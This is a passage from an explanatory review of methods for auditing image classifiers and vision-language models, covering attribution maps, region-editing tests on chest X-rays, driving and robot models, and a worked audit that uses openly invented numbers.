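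| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the model that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but only weak evidence that it does.

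To represent an auditor who doesn't know about the cue, Adebayo and colleagues explained images without it and compared the maps from the two kinds of model. They conclude that such an auditor couldn't detect a visible cue from the maps. The figures for the tag don't show this directly, because the maps did differ for three of the four methods, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the paper's scale. But an auditor normally has only one model and can't make this comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The background blur was hard to detect even when Adebayo and colleagues knew about it.

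These experiments used pixel maps, but the false alarms also matter for region methods that add up pixel scores, such as XRAI. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued in response that some post hoc explanations may help detect unknown cues, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

Later work tries to make the search more automatic. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* removes one patch token at a time and checks whether the important ones lie outside the object's bounding box. It found that the same architecture could rely on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on how it was trained. The method can catch a watermark in the corner of an image, but not one printed across the object. Like other leave-one-out tests, it can also miss cues that cover several patches.

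*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts inside a transformer that the model relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased images. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. No person has to inspect the maps, but someone has to supply the unbiased images, which is difficult if nobody knows what the bias is. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) creates altered images that explain the model's decisions and uses a teacher's feedback on them to correct the model. It reports better results than alternative methods on five datasets. The method doesn't need prior knowledge of the cue, but the teacher still has to recognise which changes shouldn't matter.

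### Testing explanations of chest X-rays

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested 11 attribution methods on six of these models. They started with 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", using X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around the findings. For each model, they kept only the questions that passed three checks:

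1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer changes when an image editor removes the finding from the expert's box.
3. The answer stays the same when the editor alters the area outside the box instead.

Only about 5% of model-question combinations passed all the checks, with the share ranging from 1.4% to 20.3% across models and datasets. On ImaGenome, one of the three datasets, the general-purpose model Gemma3-4B answered 85% of questions correctly, but only 3% passed all the checks. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed.

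Part of the explanation may be that the questions all concern findings that experts had marked, so the correct answer always seems to be "yes". A model that always outputs "yes" would then get every question right and pass none of the checks. Failing the checks also doesn't prove that a model used the wrong region, because the editor may have left traces of the finding, or the model may have needed both the finding and something outside the box.

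Xiong and colleagues then compared each method's highlighted area with the expert's box on the questions that passed. These percentages are the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
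| Sliding occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scores best among the existing methods on two datasets, but mostly because it highlights such a large area. It covered nearly all of every expert box, but the boxes made up only 39% of the highlighted area on ImaGenome and 8% on VinDR-CXR. Choosing a better threshold for three other methods raised their averages to 25–26%, still well below MedFocus's 38%.

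MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It works with named parts of the body:

1. It chooses the best match for the patient's X-ray from 16 normal X-rays with outlines of 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and each lung.
2. It transfers the outlines using unbalanced optimal transport. This treats brightness as material and finds the cheapest way to rearrange one image into the other. "Unbalanced" means that some material may appear or disappear, as happens when disease changes the tissue.
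3. MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, refines the outlines.
4. The method blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four left-right pairs, such as both lungs.
5. It selects the region or pair that lowers the probability of the original answer the most.

For an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the effect of blacking out region c is

Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, ln p(y_t, original image) − ln p(y_t, c blacked out))

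If the answer is a single "yes" whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, Δ is ln 3, or about 1.1. If no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, MedFocus reports the whole image instead.

Written reasoning makes this measure harder to interpret. Increases in a token's probability count as zero, so they don't cancel out the decreases. In a text of 100 tokens, a fall of 1% per token would reduce the probability of the whole text by 63%, which easily passes the threshold. Xiong and colleagues found that models seemed to use anatomical regions more consistently when they wrote out their reasoning, and suggest that the reasoning itself encourages this, but the length of the text could produce the same result.

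They also checked whether a black box disrupts the models wherever it is placed. On a subset of questions, the original answer's average probability was 0.22 when the region MedFocus chose was blacked out, and 0.57 when a box of the same size was blacked out elsewhere. This is good evidence that location matters, but the comparison somewhat favours MedFocus because it tries 15 regions and pairs of regions and keeps the one with the largest effect, while the control is a single box. Comparing that effect with the largest of 15 control effects would be fairer.

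The regions can also be too large to be informative. On ImaGenome, the selected area included the left lung in 75% of cases, and a map that selects a whole lung can't show which part of it mattered. The benchmark also leaves out wrong answers, because Xiong and colleagues consider the correct region undefined when the answer is wrong. An auditor can still test whether replacing a region corrects a wrong answer, even without knowing in advance which region should have mattered.

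Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, used a simpler test. In 300 X-rays, they blacked out the area that defines each labelled disease and checked whether the model still reported it. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4% for the paper's own model. MedGemma 1.5's rate differed widely between diseases, at 75% for collapsed lungs and 0% for fluid around the lungs.

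A model that still reports a collapsed lung after the relevant area is blacked out must be using something else, such as a chest tube or a general tendency to report disease. A low rate of such reports is harder to interpret because the test had no control region. The paper's own model might drop a finding whenever a large area of the image is black. It also reported disease every time it received no image, so its 4% rate doesn't show that its reports always depend on the image.

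### Driving, robots and harmful images

Few studies seem to edit regions of street scenes to find out why a detector missed a pedestrian. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) studies a related question, but it appears to compare existing groups of pedestrians without editing the images. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when the lower body was hidden, 12.2 points higher when the upper body was hidden and 4.7 points higher when the head was hidden. People with hidden legs may also be farther away or in more crowded scenes, so the hidden legs may not explain the whole difference. Covering the legs of pedestrians that the detector had found, and separately covering an equal area beside them, would distinguish these explanations.

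Newer driving systems include vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. Some of these models also write out their reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object that this reasoning relies on, reruns the model, and measures how both the reasoning and the planned path change. If a model writes that it is slowing for a cyclist but plans the same path after the cyclist is removed, the cyclist probably didn't affect the path.

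*CausalDriveBench* (2026) shows why the written reasoning isn't enough. In one scene, researchers gave two driving models five different pieces of reasoning, including ones for an emergency stop and for left and right turns. When the models had the camera images, their planned paths were almost identical across all five. For one model, AlpaMayo-1.5, the reasoning had no measurable effect even when the researchers hid the other inputs. The test hid whole types of input, so it doesn't identify which image regions determined the path.

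For robots, *VLA-Trace* (2026) hides the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background, and measures how much performance drops. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) separates regions that the task requires from irrelevant ones, then measures how sensitive the robot's actions are to the irrelevant ones. Both approaches can reveal that a robot depends on an irrelevant detail, such as the pattern of the tablecloth. But a single altered action also changes what the camera records next, so *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) lets the robot continue after each intervention and measures whether it completes the task. It intervenes on types of input during different phases of the task rather than on image regions, but the same precaution applies to regions.

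*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 3,020 images in nine safety categories for testing harmful-image classifiers. An image editor changes only the feature that makes a picture unsafe, such as an insulting gesture. An auditor can then run a classifier on the original and edited versions. If it labels both safe, it has missed the gesture. If it labels both unsafe, it may be reacting to something else in the scene. Explaining a mistaken refusal also requires edits that shouldn't change the answer, such as replacing a harmless kitchen knife with a spoon.

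### Do maps help people find faulty models?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew about possible spurious cues and others didn't. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
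|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores show how much the model depends on concepts that a person has chosen. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both these scores and a warning. The SmoothGrad map seems to have helped a little, since the faulty model's median rating was 3 with the map and 4 without any explanation, while the normal model's was 4 in both cases. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital wouldn't want its auditors to be undecided about a faulty model.

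This study asked people to judge a whole model rather than catch individual mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar images from the training set. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that written reasoning supported error auditing, shortened the time to finish a report and increased radiologists' confidence, though extra confidence helps only if the reports are right.

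There is therefore little evidence on whether region maps help people catch errors. A direct test would give auditors a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, with real maps, maps of random regions, or no maps. It would count the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject.

### A worked audit

Suppose radiologists flag 100 X-rays on which a model reported a collapsed lung that the patient didn't have. All the numbers in this example are invented. The auditor proceeds as follows:

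1. Divide each X-ray into about 20 regions and black out each one in turn. Select the region that lowers the "collapsed lung" score the most.
2. Replace the selected region with realistic, healthy-looking tissue, a fill that played no part in the selection.
3. Make the same kind of edit to a random control region of the same size.
4. Ask a radiologist who doesn't know the model's new outputs to reject edits that look false or change anything else.
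5. Run the model on the remaining images and count how often it stops reporting a collapsed lung.

The radiologist rejects edits for ten X-rays, leaving 90.

| | Control edit reverses output | Control edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected region reverses output | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Selected region doesn't | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 18 | 72 | 90 |

Replacing the selected region reversed 60% of the errors, compared with 20% for the control, a difference of 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 28 to 52). The 40 errors that only the selected region reversed are the strongest cases. In another 14, the control worked too, so the output may have been close enough to the threshold for any edit to change it.

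Without a proper control, the auditor could report a much more impressive result that was due only to chance. If replacing any region had an independent 20% chance of reversing an error, regardless of the error's cause, at least one of 20 regions would do so in 99% of X-rays. The auditor could then truthfully report that 99 of 100 errors can be corrected by replacing a region, without having learned what caused them. The auditor therefore selects one region first and then tests it with a different fill.

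Now suppose that 26 of the 40 strongest cases involve a chest tube. This is medically plausible because a tube can stay in place after the lung has re-expanded, and iFAM's results on X-rays also pointed to tubes. The auditor should test the idea on new images, so they take 120 X-rays without a tube on which the model correctly reports no collapsed lung. When they add a tube, the model reports a collapsed lung in 66 of the images (55%). Adding a heart-monitor wire of the same length has this effect in 12 (10%). The rate for tubes is Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score, applied to a cue that the audit discovered. At 0.55, it falls between their limits for a normal model and one that relies on the cue, so the tube strongly affects the output but doesn't always determine it.

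The auditor can then report: "Replacing the selected region reversed 54 of 90 testable errors, compared with 18 when control regions were replaced. On new X-rays, adding a chest tube produced a false report of a collapsed lung in 66 of 120 images, while adding a monitor wire did so in 12." They should also disclose the ten rejected X-rays. If all ten had been testable, replacing the selected region could have reversed from 54 to 64 of the original 100 errors.

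The auditor can't report that tubes cause 26% of the model's errors, because the sample contains only false alarms that radiologists noticed and no collapsed lungs that the model missed. Finding out whether the model misses untreated patients would require X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes. The auditor also can't rule out a regional cause for the 32 errors that neither edit reversed. In those X-rays, two regions may each have been enough to produce the error, so the next step is to replace regions in pairs, again with matched controls.
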